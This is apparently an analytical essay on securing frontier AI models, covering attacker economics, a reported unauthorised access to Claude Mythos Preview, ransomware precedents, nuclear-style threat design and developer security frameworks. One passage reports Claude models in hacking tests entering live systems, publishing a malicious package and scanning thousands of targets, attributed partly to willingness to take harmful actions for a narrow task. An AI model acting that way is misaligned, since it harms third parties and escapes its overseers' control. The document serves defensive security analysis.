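Not every attack through people is expensive, though. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop considered human intelligence the most serious threat to research secrets, and much of their worry was about employees saying too much at conferences or social events. They thought even OC1 attackers could trick staff or exploit what former employees know. Getting a particular person to do a particular thing and keeping it secret is expensive. AI can write the first messages to a possible recruit, as it did for the operator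 who approached people in Syria, but a nervous engineer may want to meet someone before he hands over his employer's most valuable files.

Patience is also hard for an attacker to get from an AI model. According to research that RAND cites, most advanced persistent threats (hacking groups that are often state-backed) go undiscovered for years. An agent who applies for a job at a developer may need months to get hired and longer to earn access to the weights. A criminal who needs money this month is unlikely to wait that long, while an intelligence service can keep paying its agent even if he never succeeds.

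A patient attacker also gives the developer more chances to notice something. But the developer has to keep looking for all those years, and will find little if the agent does nothing unusual until the last week.

### The attacker's sum

A grade describes what an attacker can do, but it doesn't say whether an attack is worth his while. A simple sum helps with that. An attempt pays, on average, when

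value of success × chance of success > cost of the attempt.

The following figures are invented, except for the $2 million, which is about what GTG-50020 hoped to get for one victim's data. They illustrate what happens when better tools make the same attack ten times cheaper.

| Illustrative attacker | Value of success | Chance of success | Value × chance | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
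| Lone criminal | $2 million | 1% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Criminal group | $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| State service | $200 million | 20% | $40 million | $5 million | $500,000 |

At the old cost, only the state service has a reason to attack, so a lower cost just saves it money. The criminal group gains a reason once the attack costs less than half as much as before. The lone criminal gains one when it costs less than a fifth as much, but with an OC2 budget of $10,000, he can't afford the attack until the cost has fallen the full tenfold, unless he uses a stolen key.

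An attack breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of succeeding. For the criminal group, this break-even chance was 10% at the old cost, so defences that held its chance of success to 5% made an attack unprofitable. At the new cost the break-even chance is 1%, so the same defences no longer make it unprofitable. If an attack becomes ten times cheaper, the developer has to make success ten times less likely to keep the same attackers away. AI may also raise an attacker's chance of success, which would make the developer's job harder.

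It is difficult to estimate what an attack costs a state. RAND gives the example of an exploit that takes over the Chrome browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit can reuse it, so the next attack adds much less cost. If the state used it on ten targets, the exploit would cost $50,000 per target, though each use makes it more likely that somebody will discover and fix the flaw.

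The value to a state of what an AI company holds can also change quickly. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data around the world. An intelligence service that reads other countries' messages might pay more for one of those discoveries than for a model. A mathematical discovery may also be short enough to memorise, in which case limits on how much data can leave a building would not protect it.

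The sum gives an average, which can be misleading for someone who can try only once. The lone criminal has a 99% chance of losing his $10,000, and many people would refuse that bet even though it pays on average. Someone who can automate the attack and aim it at hundreds of companies has less reason to refuse.

The costs in the table also leave out punishment. Suppose the lone criminal thinks he has a 2% chance of going to prison, and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. That adds $20,000 to his cost and brings the total to $30,000, which is more than the $20,000 he can expect to gain. The risk of punishment adds almost nothing to the cost for an intelligence officer working from his own country's capital.

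## Why an intruder's good behaviour should not be assumed

RAND's grades leave out restraint, the limits an actor keeps to by choice or from fear of consequences. An intruder who only looks around does little damage, so if most intruders did only that, a developer could use cheaper controls. In April 2026, the first people known to have used Claude Mythos Preview without permission described themselves in roughly this way.

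### The Discord group

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier. The report relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Members of the forum, a channel on the chat service Discord, look for information about unreleased AI models and use bots to search public websites for details developers have left there.

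Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints an extract from the report explaining how the group got in. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and so already had permission to use some of them. The group guessed where Anthropic had put the new model from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier ones. It knew that pattern from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models. The trade site VKTR adds that the group tried several approaches before one worked, so it didn't find the model by accident.

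According to Bloomberg's source, the members wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc. They had sent Mythos no requests about hacking and instead gave it tasks such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. The source also said the group could use "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. People familiar with the matter told Techopedia (*Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*) that the activity took place on an external development platform, separate from the systems that serve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had not said whether anyone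 had removed data or what the intruders had asked the model to do.

Anthropic does not seem to have published the results of its investigation. The closest it has come is its September report on misuse, in which it reports no hacking with Mythos. But the report covers only selected cases, and Anthropic might have left out a few people building websites even if it had confirmed everything they said.

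### The reassuring argument

The episode could be taken as good news. Strangers got hold of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, and no known attack followed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) objected at the time that intent is a poor safeguard when the tool can write working exploits by itself. To see how poor, it helps to write down what someone would have to believe in order to rely on it:

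1. The intruder the developer knows about is typical of all its intruders.
2. That intruder's account of itself is true.
3. The intruder will keep the access to itself.
4. Its aims will not change.
5. Other people who could get in the same way are like it.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. They probably aren't independent, since an honest group is also more likely to keep its access to itself. That dependence would raise the combined chance, but never above 80%.

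### Whether the known intruder is typical

Finding that one intruder is harmless provides very little evidence about the others. To be 95% confident that fewer than one intruder in 20 is harmful, a developer would have to examine 59 randomly chosen intruders and find them all harmless.

The intruders the public hears about are probably milder than average. The public knows about the Discord group because someone talked to a reporter, which a spy has every reason not to do. A criminal also has every reason to keep quiet until he is ready to demand money.

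Suppose a developer has 20 intruders, ten curious and ten hostile. If each curious one has a 20% chance of telling a reporter and each hostile one has a 1% chance, reporters will hear from an average of two curious intruders and 0.1 hostile ones. About 95% of the intruders in the news would be curious, although half of all the intruders are hostile. These figures are invented, but curious intruders will be overrepresented in the news whenever they are much more willing to talk than hostile ones.

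Anthropic's threat reports have the opposite bias. They come from a team that looks for misuse, so counting their cases would make intruders seem more hostile than they are. A developer cannot use either the press or the threat reports to work out what share of its intruders are harmless.

### Whether its account is true

The screenshots and live demonstration the group gave Bloomberg are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't show what its members did during the rest of the two weeks.

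The public has only an anonymous source's word that the group was harmless. In the extract, this source appears to be the person whose contract work gave the group access. If so, the source could lose their job or be prosecuted, and would have a strong reason to describe the group as harmless even if it wasn't.

The claim about other unreleased models weakens the reassuring argument whether or not it is true. Either the group had reached much more than one model, or the only source who has vouched for its behaviour exaggerates.

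Anthropic may be able to check the group's account of how it used Mythos. If the company's 30-day record of Mythos use covered the vendor's platform in April, Anthropic could have read the group's requests from the first day. A developer without such records has no good way to check what an intruder says it did.

Criminals have a mixed record of keeping promises. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, some groups that use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) promised to spare hospitals. One of them, Maze, said on 18 March that it would stop attacking medical organisations until the situation had stabilised. Three days later, it published personal records stolen from Hammersmith Medicines Research, a British company that runs drug trials. Maze had broken in on 14 March, so it may have reasoned that the promise covered only new attacks, but that would have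 made little difference to the people whose records it published.

### Whether the access stays with the group

By the time the public heard of the Mythos case, a handful of people were using access that Anthropic had approved for one contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker who got in and then gave colleagues access, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a group using one member's credentials. Both articles retell Bloomberg's story, and in both the person Anthropic trusted passed the access on.

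Any member could have passed the access on again. Criminals pay for ordinary AI accounts, so access to a model that nobody else could buy would presumably have fetched far more. Criminals could also have stolen it from a member. The logins that criminals gave away on Telegram in August came from infected computers, and the computer of an enthusiast who downloads a lot of unofficial tools may be easier to infect than a bank's.

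The best-known example of a tool passing from a restrained user to an unrestrained one is EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA built for a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it to spy for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and the public still doesn't know how the group obtained it.

On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service. The health service estimated that it cancelled about 19,000 appointments as a result.

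Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In one sense the NSA acted responsibly at the end, but the damage happened anyway. For years its restraint had determined how the exploit was used, but after the leak other people could use the exploit however they chose.

The comparison with Mythos isn't exact, because a developer can still shut down a leaked account. But an exploit the intruder had already made with the model might be a short file, and a thief who copied it from the intruder's laptop could use it as freely as WannaCry's makers used EternalBlue.

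### Whether its aims will change

Ransomware groups can also lose their restraint over time. When DarkSide started advertising in August 2020, it promised not to attack hospitals, schools or charities. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers behind another group, ALPHV, to DarkSide. ALPHV also had rules against some targets at first.

In December 2023 the FBI seized ALPHV's websites. ALPHV responded by lifting most of its rules and telling its affiliates, the hackers who used its software in attacks, that they could now attack hospitals. Over the next two months, it named more victims in healthcare than in any other sector. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large part of the American health system, and pharmacies across the country had trouble filling prescriptions.

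The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept all of it and disappeared. The affiliate still had the stolen data and took it to another group, which demanded a second payment. Even if ALPHV had meant to keep its word to the victim, it couldn't have guaranteed the data's safety, because it didn't control the only copy.

Some of the pressures on a ransomware group could also affect a Discord channel of hobbyists, although the two are very different and most curious people never become extortionists. The hobbyists may fall out or lose their jobs, and new members may want something else. GTG-50020 moved in the other direction, from targeting hotels and payment companies to targeting AI developers, which at least shows that an actor's past targets don't reliably predict its next ones.

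The group's own source said it avoided hacking requests because Anthropic might notice them. People who hold back to protect their access have less reason to do so once they expect to lose it. The group made that loss much more likely by talking to Bloomberg, so any member who wanted to try something dangerous would have had less to lose in the hours before the story appeared.

### Who else could take the same route

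Lindner, the security chief who thought a leak was bound to happen, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China".

He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, and a state's ability to get in doesn't show that it did. But he was right that if this group, with no visible budget, could use a route, better-funded attackers who found it could too. Other people also had the data from the Mercor breach, including whoever stole it.

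Fewer people could have got in this way than some of the coverage suggested. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe as saying the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". That may describe the last step, but they also needed a contractor's permission to use Anthropic's models. A stranger would have had to steal that permission, buy it or get hired.

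All of those are harder for a hobbyist than for a criminal group or an intelligence service. So the people who could have followed the Discord group were probably more hostile than the group was. Most people who were only curious would have given up at the first obstacle unless they knew a contractor. Fry similarly said that even if the group only wanted to explore, it had shown how easily such systems can be exposed.

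### Harm that nobody intends

Even if all five premises are true, an intruder could still do serious damage by accident. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show that the network's security was weak. He designed the worm to use little computing time and stay hidden, and it destroyed no files.

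Morris's worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. He realised that administrators could block it by making their computers always answer yes, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would try the same computer. Copies accumulated until machines slowed to a halt. By a common rough estimate, the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

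Morris asked a friend at Harvard for help, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to do much good. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction, dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. The court also ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he had intended to get into the computers without permission, not that he had intended any damage.

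A user of a modern AI agent gives up more control than Morris did, because the agent chooses many of the steps itself. In the summer of 2026, people with permission and good intentions had accidents of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Someone had misconfigured a third-party test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

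*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the effects of the first three incidents. One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed similar accidents with its own models, so it may not have known about the problem until then.

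These models were running without their usual safeguards, and the testers had asked them to hack something. A request for a simple website is much less likely to lead to similar harm. But Anthropic partly blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and an intruder who moves on to more ambitious projects could run into the same problem. He would probably have no colleagues checking his records afterwards, and he might be afraid to warn anyone.

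Criminals can also accidentally hit a victim they are trying to avoid. In September 2020 ransomware locked about 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. The ransom note was addressed to the university, and the attackers handed over the decryption key for free when police told them they had hit a hospital. German authorities linked the attack to DoppelPaymer, a group that had promised that spring to provide free decryption if it hit a hospital by mistake.

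By then the hospital had been turning ambulances away. One patient died after an ambulance took her to another city, although prosecutors later could not prove that the delay had caused her death. The hospital took weeks to recover, even though DoppelPaymer kept its promise.

### The arithmetic of many intruders

So far the discussion has mostly concerned one group. A developer has to worry about everyone who gets in, and small individual risks add up quickly. If each of *n* independent intruders has probability *p* of doing serious harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

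1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of intruders | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |

If each intruder has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, any one of them will very probably cause none, but it is more likely than not that at least one of 14 will. To keep the total risk from 20 intruders below 10%, each one's risk would have to be about 0.5% or less.

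Nobody has measured *p*, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. For hobbyists who build websites, 5% may be far too high. But an average can mislead when some intruders are much more dangerous than others. Nineteen hobbyists with a 0.5% risk each have only a 9% chance of producing serious harm between them. Adding one extortionist with a 50% risk raises that to 55%. A developer would then learn more from finding out whether the extortionist is there than from studying the hobbyists.

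The formula is also correct only if each intruder behaves independently of the others. The members of a Discord channel share a login, talk to each other and would probably lose their access on the same day, so they are not fully independent. In the extreme case, where either all of them do harm or none does, the chance of any harm stays at 5% however many there are.

It is more realistic to assume that the intruders' risks are partly dependent than that they are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes an easy recipe for a serious attack. If that happens, each intruder has a 41% chance of doing harm, and otherwise the chance is 1%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 intruders does harm is 26%, compared with 64% if the risks were independent.

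If the recipe does appear, about eight of the 20 intruders will do harm at once, when defenders are least able to cope. The expected number of harmful intruders is one whether or not their behaviour is linked in this way. But the link makes a harmless year more likely, so several harmless years in a row are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### The unilateralist's curse

The formula applies even when nobody means harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. In one example, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Each scientist has to decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help people build defences or help someone build a weapon.

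Each scientist estimates the value of publishing a discovery, with some error. When they all act on their own judgement, only one of them has to favour publishing for the discovery to come out. The outcome therefore depends on the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too high, and the error tends to grow with the size of the group.

In a simple version of their model, the true value of the action is −1, meaning that it does more harm than good, and each person's error in estimating that value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 58% with five people and 97% with 20.

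Someone with unauthorised access to a restricted model might find a flaw in widely used software and publish it to force the maker to fix it. Another intruder might post instructions for getting access to the model, to embarrass the developer into improving security. Morris made a similar decision when he released his worm, as he also thought he was showing people something they needed to know.

Such decisions sometimes turn out well, as the group's contact with Bloomberg may have done if that was how Anthropic learned of the problem. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting, which is hard for intruders. They don't know who else has access, and they are usually hiding from the developer and the software's maker, who could best tell them whether publishing a flaw would be dangerous.

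### The case for weighing intent

Ignoring intent altogether would be a mistake. Threat assessments commonly consider an actor's intent as well as its capability, which avoids a lot of wasted effort. For example, France has nuclear missiles that could destroy British cities, but Britain doesn't spend money defending against them.

Intel's Threat Agent Library, which Timothy Casey described in a 2007 paper, sorts the people who might harm a company's information into 22 types, such as the thief, the government spy and the untrained employee. It describes each type by eight attributes, including skill, resources and intent. Another attribute, limits, records how far the person will go in breaking laws and professional rules.

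| Limit in Intel's library | What the actor will do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Obeys the law and the rules of a profession | The researcher who reported a flaw to METR |
| Legal | Obeys the law | A company that distils a model under a licence that allows it |
| Extra-legal, minor | Breaks the law in small, non-violent ways | The Discord group, by its own account |
| Extra-legal, major | Takes no account of the law | GTG-50014, which extorted companies with stolen data |

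The examples are not Intel's, and the Discord group's classification depends on whether its account is true. This limits the library's usefulness to a developer, because it lists the types of actor to expect, but someone looking at an unfamiliar login can't tell which type is using it. The library also includes careless and untrained employees because they can do damage without hostile intent.

Fear of punishment does restrain even some people with no respect for the law. In May 2021 an attack with DarkSide's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, and promised to check its affiliates' targets more carefully. Within about a week it said it was closing, citing pressure from the United States and the loss of its servers. Some criminal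 forums banned advertisements for ransomware.

The restraint had an effect while the threat of retaliation was fresh, but the FBI's later findings about ALPHV show that it did not last. The Discord group's behaviour fits the same pattern. If the group's source was truthful, its members avoided hacking because they thought Anthropic might be watching. Anthropic's monitoring would then have reduced the harm from an intrusion it had failed to prevent.

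A developer can reasonably rely on the restraint it creates through monitoring and the threat of prosecution, as long as it keeps monitoring. It has much less reason to rely on an intruder's character, and neither measure would do much to restrain a foreign intelligence service running stolen weights.

### Using restraint to rank responses

A developer can't assume that whoever gets past its access controls will behave well. It has to set the controls before it knows who will try to get past them, and the same controls apply to everyone. If it designs them with only hobbyists in mind, any criminal or spy who can use the hobbyists' methods can also get in.

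After an intrusion, the developer can use evidence about the particular intruder to decide how to use its limited staff. Suppose it discovers two intruders on the same morning, and its records show that one has been building websites while the other has been asking for exploits against a hospital's software supplier. It should cut off both immediately, because closing an account does little harm compared with misjudging the person using it. But its investigators should start with the second intruder, and warn the supplier before they try to identify the website builder.

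The ranking is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Records of what an intruder asked for are better evidence than what he told a journalist, and a complete record is better than a sample. If the records are missing, or the intruder could have deleted them, the developer doesn't know which of the two kinds of intruder it is dealing with, and it should investigate as if he were the second kind until it finds out.

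## Choosing which intruders a control must stop and whom to admit

No access control stops everyone, so a developer has to choose which intruders each control must stop. Nuclear regulators have made this kind of choice for decades. No company can defend a power plant against an invading army, but guards who can stop only vandals are not enough. Regulators therefore specify a design basis threat, the strongest adversary a plant's protection must withstand.

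### How nuclear regulators set the threat

American regulations have included design basis threats since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants. The NRC has one for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could go into a bomb. Unlike a saboteur, who only has to reach the right equipment, a thief also has to get out.

The rule, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), requires operators to prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may come in several groups from different directions. They may have help from an employee who passes on information, or who disables alarms and joins the violence. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks.

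The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that further details are in documents the public cannot see. This lets operators know what attacks they must be able to stop without revealing to attackers how strong they need to be. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* adds that the NRC must stage mock attacks on plants at least once every three years.

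The rule covers attacks from land, water and the internet, but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The NRC left defence against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies, so plant owners don't have to buy anti-aircraft guns.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, explains how a country can arrive at such a list. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* divides the work into five tasks:

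1. Go through the known threats and remove adversaries that lack the ability to cause unacceptable harm, or that have neither the motivation nor the intention.
2. Group the rest into types, and describe what each type can do.
3. Adjust the descriptions for policy reasons, such as cost or a wish to be cautious about gaps in the intelligence.
4. Adapt them to the particular site.
5. Consult the people affected and settle the final version.

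The IAEA advises regulators to be careful about ruling out a highly capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive. They should record why they ruled out any adversary, so that they can reconsider when new information arrives. They shouldn't rule one out because the existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove those defences. They also shouldn't combine the most extreme features of every adversary into one, because each description has to be of an adversary that could exist.

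The government is mainly responsible for defending against adversaries above the chosen limit, although the operator may still have to help. The IAEA suggests reviewing the whole assessment regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something important changes.

### Applying the method to a model

A developer can follow much the same method in four steps. It should go through the steps separately for each kind of access, because someone with an account can do different things from someone with the weights.

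1. State the worst use that the access allows.
2. Find the strongest actor with a motive to seek it.
3. Decide whether that actor's success would be tolerable.
4. Record the risk that the company accepts, with the reason, the person who accepted it and a date to look at it again.

The table applies the first three steps to an imaginary model with hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview. The last column uses RAND's attacker grades (OC1 to OC5). Another developer could reasonably choose differently.

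| Access | Worst plausible use | Strongest actor with a motive | Would one success be tolerable? | Possible target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public account with filters | Ordinary crime or spying, done faster | State service | Yes, if the developer finds and closes the account | Stop OC1 and OC2, detect the rest |
| Trusted access account | Working exploits for widely used software | State service or its contractor | Only for a short time | Stop OC3, detect OC4 |
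| Thousands of accounts for distillation | A partial copy without filters | Rival AI company | Depends on which abilities the copy gains | Stop OC3 |
| Model weights | Every ability, unwatched and for good | State service's top-priority operation | No | Stop OC4, and seek government help with OC5 |

State services appear in three of the four rows, but the targets differ because the developer can undo some kinds of access and not others. GTG-20006, the probable Russian intelligence operation, used ordinary Claude accounts until Anthropic found it. The operation harmed its victims, but a developer would have to vet every customer to keep every spy off its public products. If someone steals the model's weights, however, the developer cannot revoke their access.

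The IAEA's warnings apply here too. Fable's filters frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills, but Anthropic might relax those filters later, so it would be wrong to drop Zhipu from its list of intruders because of them. The warning about super-attackers is harder to apply than it was a few years ago. A lone criminal with a huge computing budget would once have been implausible, but whoever stole METR's key in March could have been one.

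Step 4 is easy to skip because people dislike signing a document that says a foreign government could take the company's most valuable asset. A company that skips it still decides which intruders not to stop, but has no record of why. With a record, a new head of security can see that her predecessor left out bribed employees on purpose, and can check whether the reason is still good.

### What developers say they will stop

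In the nuclear industry the regulator decides which attackers count. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves and published some of their choices.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closest to a design basis threat. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard was meant to protect weights from activists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and a few other groups with state-level resources.

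In May 2025, shortly before its first release under this standard, Anthropic widened the exclusions from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company worried mainly that an unguarded model would help many people with biological or chemical weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway.

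The argument has some merit, but the two routes differ more than it implies. A developer can usually fix a jailbreak, but if one employee published the weights, everyone with enough chips would permanently have an unguarded model. The argument also doesn't apply to hacking, where a single criminal group with an unguarded model could do a great deal of damage.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new such weapons, it thinks the industry probably needs security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but Anthropic itself plans only protections that are at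 least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of misuse.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that even users backed by "top-tier states" should not be able to use a stolen model to help cause a catastrophe, and that controls should restrain the company's own chief executive. It promises research into much stronger security and thorough monitoring of its AI development, but says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide standard.

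That recommendation also doesn't match RAND's definitions. Anthropic expects that stopping top-tier states would take roughly SL4, but RAND designed SL4 for a state's standard operations and SL5 for its top priorities, which would surely include a model that could automate AI research.

Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it could not protect a model well enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company changed course because it thought a careful company that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead. Even if that is right, it doesn't make a foreign intelligence service any less likely to steal the weights.

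None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic handles other dangers elsewhere. The policy therefore doesn't specify how a model's ability to write exploits affects which thieves Anthropic must stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do include hacking. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists the kinds of security control that a model with "High" capability needs, without tying them to a grade of attacker. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI said it would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels directly. Either company may have revised its framework since.

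| Developer and version | Security target for weights | Attackers left out or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better; roughly SL4 only as advice to the industry | No firm commitment to stop targeted state attacks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of controls for "High" models | Names no grade of attacker |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About SL2 for serious help with hacking, up to SL4 for automating AI research | Attackers above the level for each ability |

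Google DeepMind's version is the easiest to check, because an auditor could compare the company's defences with a public scale. The scale also shows how modest some of the targets are. SL2 should stop a professional opportunist, but a crime syndicate that wanted a hacking model could be far more capable than that.

All three companies have also linked their safeguards to what their competitors do. That may be realistic, but it means none of their published standards is a fixed minimum, unlike a nuclear operator's. In late 2026, security reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a promise to stop states would also have been hard to keep.

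When a nuclear regulator decides that plants need not defend against a certain attacker, the government takes over that defense, but it does not automatically do so when an AI developer makes the same decision. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and compared four ways to govern AI security. They thought mandatory government standards had the best chance of stopping state attackers but would burden the industry most. Voluntary cooperation would avoid that burden but improve security only in places. They placed an industry certificate and a scheme limited to companies that sell to the government between these two.

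Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI could become. Developers who warn of catastrophe are in effect arguing for the strictest option, even if they don't design their controls to stop the attackers most able to steal their models.

### Vetting the people who get in

A developer also has to decide whom to let in through trusted access, since an intruder may find it easier to apply than to break in.

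In October 2024, Anthropic planned to assess partners who needed looser safeguards on how trustworthy they were overall and whether their intended use was beneficial (Anthropic, 2026). Its Cyber Verification Program now applies something like the test of intended use in detail, since applicants request a level of access that matches their work.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relied more on identity when it began in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still more freedom could seek an invitation.

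Intruders have already exploited weaknesses in both approaches elsewhere. GTG-50020 hijacked real people's identity checks, and GTG-1002 lied about its purpose by posing as a security firm. A contractor like QTFY, which worked for Chinese state clients, could pass both tests with real passports and customers.

Vetting works better when it requires evidence that takes a long time to fake, such as clients who will confirm that they ordered a test, or years of published flaw reports. Few criminals would spend three years building a reputation, though an intelligence service might. These requirements are also harder to meet for a talented student or a small firm in a country where the developer knows nobody. Giving such applicants a lower grade of access and raising it as they build a record seems fairer than refusing them.

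Developers also admit people they don't think of as customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure at the data-labelling vendors that supply people to work on Anthropic's models. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April.

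The timing and the involvement of contractors fit the Discord group, so this may well be Anthropic's account of the same intrusion. However, Bloomberg's source described guessing where the model was, while The Next Web describes a flaw that gave the contractors a key. In both versions, the weak point was a group of workers outside the company. A developer gains little from interviewing every applicant to its trusted access scheme if a vendor can give a new hire similar access after a much lighter check.

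### How many people to admit

Even honest, carefully vetted people lose laptops and fall for phishing. If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it or having it stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for a group of *n* people.

| People with access | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Expected number of losses |
|---|---|---|
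| 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 2 |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and it may be too low for people whom criminals and spies are actively trying to rob. But for any small figure, the total risk grows with the number of people admitted. At 0.1%, a developer that admits 2,000 people should expect to lose control of someone's access every year, however trustworthy they are. To keep the yearly chance of that below 10%, it could admit only about 105 people.

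The developer can reduce the risk without removing anyone. If better vetting and security made each of the 2,000 people ten times safer, the chance of a loss would fall to 18%, the same as with 200 ordinary users. If each person had access for only one month of the year, the chance would be about 15%. Many security projects last only a few weeks, so permanent access often adds risk for no benefit.

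The calculation counts losses but ignores their severity. Losing an account that can only analyse malware matters much less than losing one that can write exploits, so a sensible scheme can have thousands of people in its lowest grade and very few in its highest. The risks are also not independent for people who share an employer, because a thief who gets into a bank's network may take fifty people's access at once. It is therefore worth limiting the number of organisations as well as the number of people.

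### Nationality and the order of 12 June 2026

The US government tried a much simpler rule for admission in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

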